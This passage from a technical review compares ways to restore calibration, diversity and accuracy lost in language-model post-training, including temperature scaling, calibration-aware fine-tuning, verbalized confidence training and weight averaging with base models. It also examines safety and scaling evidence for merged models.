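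For models below the threshold, their method (CFT) fine-tunes the assistant on multiple-choice questions with the loss

−log π(correct letter | question)

CFT trains the model's weights with the loss normally used to fit a single number, the temperature. It can also include a term for calibration error, but the reported results leave this out because it made little difference.

The second version, RCFT, trains on the text of the questions as well, which raises accuracy and pushes the model above the threshold. It therefore adds the calibration term, which the researchers recompute on each pass through the data:

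1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence.
2. Measure the accuracy in each bin.
3. Set that accuracy as the target probability for the model's top option, and share out the rest among the other options.
4. Train the model to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and these targets, along with the ordinary loss.

For instance, if the model is 90–100% confident on 100 questions and gets 70 right, the target probability for its top option on each question is 70%.

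The team trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA, and tested on 2,000 others from the same datasets. They picked four assistants with poor calibration. The official Llama-3.1-8B assistant was already reasonably well calibrated in their tests, so they used a Tülu model instead.

| Model | ECE before | One temperature | CFT | RCFT | Accuracy before | CFT | RCFT |
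|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| Olmo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

CFT had the lowest ECE for every model and had little effect on alignment. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against GPT-4o changed by −1.3 to +1.2 points.

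CFT's lead over temperature scaling depends on the measure. Class-wise ECE covers the probability of every option, not just the top one, and by this measure temperature scaling beat CFT for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that neither method had used, temperature scaling did slightly better for Tülu and Vicuna, while CFT did much better for Olmo and Mistral.

The evidence for RCFT is weaker. The paper varies the weight of the calibration term, and for three of the four models the recommended weight gave almost the same ECE as no calibration term. For Tülu the two figures were 0.090 and 0.088, while accuracy dropped from 90% to 83%. A larger weight lowered the ECE of those three models but cut their accuracy to between 42% and 49%.

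The accuracy gains are also hard to believe. Training on 3,000 questions raised Tülu's accuracy by 21 points on other questions from the same sets but by only 2 points on ARC-Challenge. Overlap between the training and test questions would explain this, though nothing in the paper confirms it. Xiao and colleagues didn't try fitting a temperature to the more accurate model afterwards, the obvious alternative to RCFT's calibration term.

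### The bilevel method

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, come from an overlapping team and tested the same four assistants. Their starting point is that a temperature fitted on one dataset often doesn't suit another. Their method, CALM, puts temperature-like adjustments into the training loss, where each token y in the vocabulary has its own temperature τ_y and offset l_y:

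p(y) ∝ exp( z_y / τ_y + l_y )

CALM is "bilevel" because one optimization sits inside another. The inner one trains the model's weights on answered examples, given the current adjustments, and is supposed to stop the model from drifting into random guessing. The outer one chooses the adjustments that make the resulting model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible, which doesn't require answers to those questions. Solving this exactly would take too much computation, so CALM estimates the inner optimum with a few ordinary training steps.

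Spreading out the predictions does not automatically stop at the correct confidence. The team chose the settings for each method that gave the lowest ECE while keeping most of the original accuracy, so where CALM stopped still depended partly on known answers.

The table gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions. The "general" columns show results after training the method on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. The "similar" columns show results after training it on multiple-choice questions like those in the test.

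| Model | Before | Temperature, general | CFT, general | CALM, general | Temperature, similar | CFT, similar | CALM, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.241 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.239 | 0.038 |
| Olmo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.237 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.245 | 0.253 |

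With general data, CALM was best for three of the models, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6% and Tülu's average score on five other benchmarks by almost 6 points. The Tülu and Mistral results also varied noticeably between training runs.

When fitted on similar questions, plain temperature scaling was better than CALM for all four models, and by a wide margin for Tülu and Mistral. A developer who has a few hundred answered questions of the right kind has little reason to use anything more complicated. Temperatures fitted on unrelated text, however, made calibration worse for Tülu and Vicuna. In the 2025 study, temperatures fitted on three sets of multiple-choice questions had improved all four models on ARC-Challenge. Temperatures seem to carry over between sets of exam questions much better than from chat data to exam questions.

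CFT gave the most surprising results, with an ECE on similar questions of 0.024 to 0.065 in 2025 and about 0.24 in 2026. Jin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The later runs may have trained the models harder, since CFT raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points in the second study and by only 1 to 4 in the first. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that training can harm calibration in this way. They taught the base model Llama-1 7B a trivial task, picking the option that contained a given word, and it became overconfident on MMLU. When they trained it only on the format of the answer, it stayed calibrated. CFT trains directly on the choice of option, so its benefit may depend on stopping early. Until someone reproduces the 2025 figures, temperature scaling is the safer choice.

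Jin and colleagues also tested open-ended questions, measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agreed in meaning, much as Nakkiran and colleagues did. When trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, CALM lowered the average error from 0.085 to 0.067. CFT, even with its best setting for each model, raised it to 0.111. Jin and colleagues didn't include temperature scaling in this test.

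### Temperature scaling or weight averaging?

Hu and colleagues prefer weight averaging to temperature scaling because temperature scaling can't improve accuracy, needs a labelled set of questions for every task, and can't improve open-ended text. They ran no experiment to compare the two methods.

The first point is true, but leaving the answers unchanged is also an advantage, because the assistant keeps all of its instruction following. Every averaged model that Hu and colleagues tested lost some. Several averaged models were more accurate than both of the models they combined, but usually by a few points at most.

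The objection about labels doesn't apply to every temperature method. He and colleagues' method needs only five answered questions per task, which it uses in the prompts, and BaseCal needs no answers at all. In practice, averaging also needs labels, because no single λ suited all the models and a careful user would need labelled tests to choose one. Averaging and fitting to the base model both require access to that model.

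The third objection is largely correct, because a temperature applied to option probabilities does not affect what the model writes. Using the same number as a sampling temperature would change the text, but a value like 2.5 would usually turn it into nonsense. Moderate sampling temperatures add some variety, as the layer-restoration experiments showed, but this variety has little to do with calibration.

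A rough comparison is possible only for calibration. These recalibration studies don't list the base models' ECE, which is needed to calculate the recovered share. The table instead shows the share of the assistant's ECE that each remedy removed. The recovered share is at least this large, because the base model's ECE can't be negative.

| Remedy | ECE removed | Instruction-following gain lost |
|---|---|---|
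| Temperature fitted to similar questions, four 7–8B models (Xiao and colleagues) | 42–60% | none |
| Temperature fitted to the base model, Llama-2-Chat 70B (He and colleagues) | 45% | none |
| Average at λ = 0.9, seven models (Hu and colleagues) | 18–66% | 2–79% |
| Average at λ = 0.5, seven models (Hu and colleagues) | 50–74% | 48–89% |

A single temperature removed nearly as much calibration error as averaging at the midpoint, without the large loss of instruction following. The models and tests differ, and Hu and colleagues' assistants started with much higher ECEs in most cases, so the ranges allow only a rough comparison. Still, it would be surprising if a direct comparison reversed the result. Fitting a temperature to Gemma-3-27B on MMLU-Pro would take very little time and would answer the question for at least one of their models.

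The two remedies can also work together. Someone who wants the extra accuracy of a merge at λ = 0.9 could fit a temperature to the merged model to remove much of the calibration error that remains after averaging.

### Confidence stated in words

Most of these results concern the probabilities a model assigns to option letters. Many users never see these probabilities, which also mean little after the model has reasoned its way to an answer. If its reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the letter B will have a probability near 100% even if the reasoning is wrong. A more natural approach is to have the model write down its confidence, such as "80%".

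According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards are systematically overconfident, and their stated confidence clusters on a few values shared by correct and incorrect answers. This clustering makes the problem harder to fix than ordinary overconfidence. If a model reports 95% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, a fitted correction can change every 95% to 60%, but it can't identify which answers are wrong.

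The standard reward partly explains the problem. As *RL-ARC* (2026) describes, it depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the stated confidence has no effect on it. One remedy adds a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a model that is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.39 if it always states 99% and 0.24 if it always states 60%. The penalty is lowest at 60%, so the model earns the most reward by stating its actual accuracy. *RL-ARC* extends this method by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

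A better reward isn't always enough to correct a model's confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures the model produces, and a model that nearly always states the same high number seldom produces another. The paper's method, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on confidence targets derived from its own sampled answers, without teaching it to imitate incorrect reasoning. The model then begins reinforcement learning with a wider range of figures. The method improved calibration on 16 benchmarks, and helped the model's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

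*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* presents CREDO, a method that reads the model's confidence in a form that training can adjust directly. When the model instead samples its confidence as a number in text, training gets only an indirect signal through the reward. CREDO also gives more weight to surprising outcomes, such as confident mistakes. It had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods tested on mathematics and code.

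Fitted corrections can still supply training targets. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) samples many answers to a question, groups them by meaning and counts how often each occurs. It then uses questions with known answers to fit a rising curve that converts these frequencies into estimated probabilities of being correct. If answers that make up 90% of the samples are right only 70% of the time, the curve maps 90% to 70%. The model then learns to state the corrected figure, so users don't have to draw many samples for every question.

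A model may already contain the information it needs to state its confidence accurately before it is trained to do so. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after training on stated confidence, most of a model's errors came with low confidence, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. The changes were concentrated in the late layers, and the paper concludes that the pre-trained model already contained the signal and that training mainly improved how the model expresses it. This is consistent with BaseCal, which recovered the base model's confidence from an assistant's internal activations, although BaseCal measured a different kind of confidence.

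## Tests of safety and of model size

Averaging and layer restoration put base weights back into an assistant. The base model wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, so these methods could weaken the assistant's safety training while recovering its calibration or diversity. A fitted temperature avoids this problem because it doesn't change what the model writes. The few safety tests of merged models cover toxicity and hazardous knowledge better than refusals.

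Most of the experiments so far used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a remedy that works at that size may not work in much larger assistants.

### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests on merges of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. On ToxiGen, a large set of hateful and harmless machine-written statements, a higher score is better. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, so a lower score is better.

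| λ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assistant) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

When base weights make up one tenth of the average, Gemma loses 65% of its post-training gain on ToxiGen but only 2% of its gain in instruction following. Qwen loses all of its ToxiGen gain and a little more.

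Merging slightly raises scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. All nine Gemma merges score higher than both the base model and the assistant, by up to 2.4 points over the higher of the two. The highest-scoring Qwen merge is 1.7 points above its base model and 4.1 above its assistant. Merges of these models also beat both original models on some ordinary knowledge tests, and the same effect presumably applies to dangerous questions. WMDP doesn't measure whether a model would share this knowledge with someone who asked.

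### What the drop on ToxiGen means

Researchers run ToxiGen in two ways, which *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of large models, calls discriminative and generative. In the discriminative test, the model labels statements as toxic or neutral and is scored on the share it labels correctly. In the generative test, the model writes text and a judge model rates how toxic it is. A drop in the discriminative score means only that the model has become worse at recognizing toxic text. The generative test would show whether it also writes more toxic text.

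Hu and colleagues describe their test as "generative toxicity", but they ran all their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard software package whose ToxiGen task requires the model to classify statements. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) likewise describes ToxiGen as a multiple-choice test of whether a model can identify hateful content.

The scores also look like they come from a classification task. Gemma scores 43.2 in the base model and in the merges at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, although its instruction following nearly doubles over that range. The simplest explanation is that these models give every statement the same label, which is right 43.2% of the time. A model that always gave the other label would then score 56.8. The Gemma merge at λ = 0.9 scores 58.2 and the Qwen merges score between 57.8 and 59.3, hardly better than a model that ignores the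 statement.

Giving the base weights a 10% share in the merge probably did not destroy Gemma's ability to recognize hateful statements, since the same merge scores within a point of the assistant on BIG-Bench Hard. The merge may still rank hateful statements above harmless ones but have a higher threshold for answering "yes". The test conditions may also have differed, because several other scores for these merges jump between λ = 0.9 and 1.

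Separate scores for toxic and neutral statements would show whether the merge now gives almost every statement the same label. *Eureka* reported both scores and found gaps of 10 to 15 points between them, even in some models with high overall accuracy. It also found significantly lower accuracy in Claude models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B than in the best models, so a low score on this test doesn't reliably indicate a dangerous assistant. The drop in the merges' scores is a reason to test them further, but it isn't evidence that they write hateful text.

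### Is a merge any riskier than the public base model?

Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk where a developer has already released the base model. They reason that anyone who wants a model without safety training can download the base model, which they call the "Safety Floor", and that a merged model is inherently at least as safe.

The argument has some force for open weights, but it leaves out how useful the model is. Gemma-3-12B's base model follows 19% of the instructions in IFEval, while the merge at λ = 0.9 follows 76%. If that merge had lost its refusals, it would be much more useful to a malicious user than the base model.

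It also doesn't help a company that wants to deploy a merged assistant. The relevant comparison is with the original assistant, which the company's users would otherwise have talked to.

A merge's safety can fall outside the range set by its parents, just as its accuracy can. All nine Qwen merges score below their base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, although Hu and colleagues state that no merged model is less safe than the base model. The scores contradict that claim, but they are weak evidence of extra danger because the gaps are small and the test probably measures classification. Hu and colleagues also advise running thorough safety tests before using a merge.

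### Refusals in merged models

Tests with harmful requests would be more informative. *AlignMerge* (2025) compared merged models with a "safety expert", a model trained to behave safely, on harmful and ambiguous requests. Plain weight merging produced a small but important set of failures. In one kind, the merged model began to refuse but then partly complied. Such answers often score low on a toxicity classifier, so a toxicity test alone could miss them.

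Merging can also improve safety. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which merging restored safety that fine-tuning had damaged. The two findings are compatible because averaging makes a model more like the model it is averaged with. If someone fine-tunes a safe assistant on medical questions and it stops refusing, averaging it with the original assistant should bring refusals back. Averaging an assistant with its base model should make it refuse less. The survey adds that a merged model may be safe in some areas and less so in others, which a single overall score would hide.

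A base model has no clean refusal score to compare with, because it needs worked examples in its prompt, and examples of refusing or complying would influence its responses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore ran safety tests only when both models in a pair were assistants. A merge can still be compared with its assistant, since both should work with the same chat prompts. This comparison is probably the most important missing experiment for merges at λ = 0.8 and 0.9.

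Layer restoration also needs a safety test. Zhang, Wang and Soh checked whether their restored models gave valid, correct and well-written answers, but not whether they still refused harmful requests.

### Does averaging work better in larger models?

Hu and colleagues report that the benefits of merging "increase dramatically with model scale". They base this mainly on MMLU-Pro results for Gemma. The table covers two model families and three tests. The first three columns of figures give the accuracy of the best spherical merge minus that of the assistant, in percentage points. The last column lists, for MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and GPQA in that order, how many of the nine merges were more accurate than both parents.

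| Model | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GPQA | Merges above both parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.8 | −1.1 | +1.1 | 5, 0, 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +4.4 | −0.4 | +2.1 | 7, 0, 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +4.1 | +0.4 | +1.9 | 9, 3, 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.3 | +0.2 | +3.5 | 7, 1, 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +5.0 | +1.4 | +1.3 | 8, 8, 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.8 | +1.8 | +2.3 | 9, 9, 4 |

The two larger Gemma models gain over 4 points on MMLU-Pro, but the gain is slightly smaller at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion. Qwen's gain on the same test is larger at 3 billion than at 7 billion. On BBH, no Gemma merge beats its assistant by as much as half a point. On GPQA, the smallest Qwen model gains the most.

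The assistants in the two larger Gemma models were less accurate on MMLU-Pro than their base models, so part of the gain only recovered that loss. Measured against the more accurate parent model, the gains are 0.8, 1.9 and 2.5 points at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They still rise with size, but much less steeply.

The claim that merging becomes more robust with model size has better support. In both families, the number of merges that beat both parents rises with size on MMLU-Pro and never falls on BBH. A user of a larger model is therefore less likely to lose accuracy by choosing the wrong λ. The exception is GPQA, where the number falls with size in Qwen.

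Alignment losses followed a similar pattern. At λ = 0.9, the smallest model in each family lost the largest share of its gain in instruction following, but the largest model did slightly worse than the middle one. These results support the view that very small models merge badly, but with three sizes per family and none above 27 billion parameters, they don't show that merging would keep improving in a much larger model. Hu and colleagues ran their safety tests on only one size per family, so those tests can't show whether safety changes with model size.

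### Forgetting across model families

Averaging is less useful if larger models lose less in the first place. Harmon and colleagues studied this with nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of further training. They compared answers question by question rather than comparing average scores. Forgetting is the share of questions that changed from right to wrong after the training, and backward transfer is the share that changed from wrong to right.

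An average score can hide losses and gains on individual questions. If a model scores 70% before and after training, it may have kept all its correct answers, or it may have lost 10% of them and gained as many new ones.

Some changes come from lucky guesses, so the study subtracts an estimate of them. If a question has k options and a model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random, the expected share of changes from right to wrong is

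F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

where a is the model's accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, about 10% of the first model's answers were lucky guesses, and 30% of those should be wrong the second time. That gives 3%, so raw forgetting of 10% becomes 7%. The correction assumes that the guesses before and after training are independent.

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low when it is under 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also brought moderate gains, especially in mathematics. In some cases of forgetting, the model may still have the knowledge but fail to produce it. For example, one programming model answered a question about a US president and then carried on writing code, which made its answer hard to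 extract.

Forgetting generally fell with model size after instruction tuning, continued pre-training on code or mathematics, and light training on reasoning examples. The light reasoning training was tested on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In assistants given heavy reasoning training, no single factor explained the results, though training on a mix of subjects seemed to help. The paper is inconsistent about whether backward transfer from instruction tuning rises or falls with size.

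Harmon and colleagues mention an earlier study by Luo and colleagues that found the opposite trend, with forgetting worsening as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. That study trained models on one task after another. Harmon and colleagues mostly tested models that developers had released, so the Harmon result is more relevant to actual assistants.

The parts of the alignment tax therefore seem to change differently with model size. Larger models forget fewer answers, but Springer and colleagues found that the gap in story diversity between base and post-trained models grew with size. If both trends continue, large assistants will need remedies for lost diversity more than for lost accuracy.

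### When merging fails

Harmon and colleagues also tested merging on three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and concluded that it does not reliably reduce forgetting. In one pair, the earlier model was the Qwen2.5 base model and the later one was Qwen2.5-Coder, which had extensive further pre-training on code. In the other two, the earlier model was the Qwen2.5 assistant and the later ones were OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, which were trained to reason step by step.

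They explain the results by weight drift, the size of the change in the weights relative to the original weights:

drift = ‖θ_after − θ_before‖ / ‖θ_before‖

| Later model | Drift | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 1.8% | small overall gain, modest forgetting |
| OpenThinker3-7B | just over 20% | repeated words and phrases, often with no final answer |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 87% | moderate to large forgetting |

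They add that s1.1, a lightly trained reasoning model with a drift of 0.6%, also merges well.

This fits the theory of averaging, in which the gap between averaging weights and averaging outputs grows roughly with the square of the change. OpenThinker3 has drifted ten times as far as OpenThinker, so its gap would be about a hundred times as large. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) found a similar pattern within a single pre-training run. Merging two neighboring checkpoints of Baichuan2 raised accuracy on a Chinese exam benchmark from 55.0% to 56.7%, but merging distant checkpoints could greatly reduce accuracy.

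Four models are too few to establish a threshold, and they differ in more than their drift. But drift is easy to calculate, so it would be sensible to check it before merging. Drift may also matter more than the number of parameters. As developers spend more on post-training, their assistants may move further from their base models, and averaging could stop working for reasons unrelated to size.

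The negative results don't contradict those of Hu and colleagues, who merged ordinary assistants with their own base models. On the multiple-choice tests, linear and spherical merging gave nearly the same results for the Gemma and Qwen pairs, which suggests that the assistants' weights had not moved far from those of their base models. This is only indirect evidence, because the two methods differed widely on IFEval for some Qwen merges.

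### The largest model tested for each remedy

| Remedy | Largest model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging an assistant with its base model | Gemma-3-27B | Hu and colleagues |
| Averaging models from before and after RLHF | about 7 billion parameters | Lin and colleagues; Ramé and colleagues |
| Restoring a block of layers | Gemma-2-9B | Zhang, Wang and Soh |
| Choosing diverse preference pairs (DivPO) | Llama-3.1-8B | Lanchantin and colleagues |
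| Rewarding diversity in reinforcement learning (Darling) | Llama-3.3-70B | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
| Protecting diversity during SFT (GEM) | Llama-3.1-8B | Li, Chen and colleagues |
| One fitted temperature | Llama-2-Chat 70B | He and colleagues |
| A temperature for every token | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Xie and colleagues |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Xiao and colleagues |

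Only Darling and the single fitted temperature were tested on models with 70 billion parameters, and both still worked. Darling gave 44% more distinct answers than the starting assistant at 70 billion parameters, compared with 4% more at 8 billion. But the two Llama assistants were different releases, and the larger one started with much less variety.

Weight averaging is possible at 70 billion parameters. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) gives recipes for merging a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model with a language-specific model of the same size. That merge combines the skills of two post-trained models, so it doesn't show whether averaging with a base model would recover calibration or diversity at that size.

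### How developers use merging

Developers routinely merge models, but seldom to recover what post-training removed. Some merges combine a model with an earlier version of itself, as the remedies in this field do. Others combine separate runs of the same training stage, or neighboring checkpoints from one run, mainly to reduce random variation.

The most relevant merge with an earlier stage is in Google's Gemma 3 models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of WARP among their post-training methods. The published version of WARP repeatedly pulls the model back towards the SFT model. Even so, the Gemma 3 assistants that Hu and colleagues tested were among the worst calibrated in their study. Their calibration might have been even worse without WARP, but averaging during post-training was evidently not enough to keep these models calibrated. This is not very surprising,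 since the SFT model may already have been overconfident.

*Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a reasoning model made from checkpoints from the SFT and reinforcement learning stages. The last step merges three checkpoints, weighted 30%, 30% and 40%. The developers wanted to keep both the gains from reinforcement learning and the SFT model's slightly better performance in mathematics. The method is close to the one Lin and colleagues proposed, but its goal is accuracy.

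*Thomson* (2026) continued pre-training a post-trained model on a new domain. This damaged the model's general abilities, and further post-training alone didn't restore them. Averaging its weights with those from before the continued pre-training recovered most of the loss. After more post-training, a merged model with enough domain training did better on both domain and general tests than one without it.

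That result may still fit the drift explanation, under which stronger training should move the weights further and make merging harder. *Thomson*'s developers trained the model again after merging, which can repair some of the damage, while Harmon and colleagues tested their merges without retraining.

In *Thomson*, the earlier model was the one with assistant skills. *Model Merging* (2026), a guide to the subject, describes similar cases where merging restored instruction following to models fine-tuned on animal sounds or robotics, and calls the practice common but perhaps less systematically studied. These are good examples of reversing forgetting, but they restore what post-training had taught the model, the opposite of recovering base-model properties.

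Sibling merges have worked well in the Olmo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that, for each of six data mixtures used late in pre-training, averaging three runs trained on the same data in different orders was at least as good as the best single run. The developers averaged three runs for the final OLMo 2 7B model and four for the 13B and 32B models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that merging two 32B runs with different random seeds improved mathematics scores by 2.9 points over one run and 1.6 over the other.

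Merging checkpoints from one run has a more mixed record:

- *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model that averages the last six checkpoints of pre-training, with more weight on later ones. The average was consistently better than any single checkpoint.
- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that averaging helped most while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was constant. The advantage had largely gone by the end of training, when the learning rate had fallen, but the developers still chose a merged checkpoint as the starting point for alignment.
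- *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports tests of several ways to merge late checkpoints. They involved trade-offs between tasks, so the developers kept a single checkpoint.

These merges take place before post-training, so they can't undo its effects, and it is unclear how much of their benefit remains afterward. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) compared models that started SFT from an average of recent checkpoints with models that started from a single checkpoint. The models that started from an average were 0.51 points ahead after 2.1 billion tokens of SFT, but 0.16 points behind after 4.2 billion.

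*Trajectory Soup* (2026) found that the advantage of its merging method largely survived SFT. The method merges selected checkpoints from several runs, which gave larger gains than merging within one run, so there was more to preserve. The gains in the first study were so small that the change from 0.51 to −0.16 may be mostly noise.
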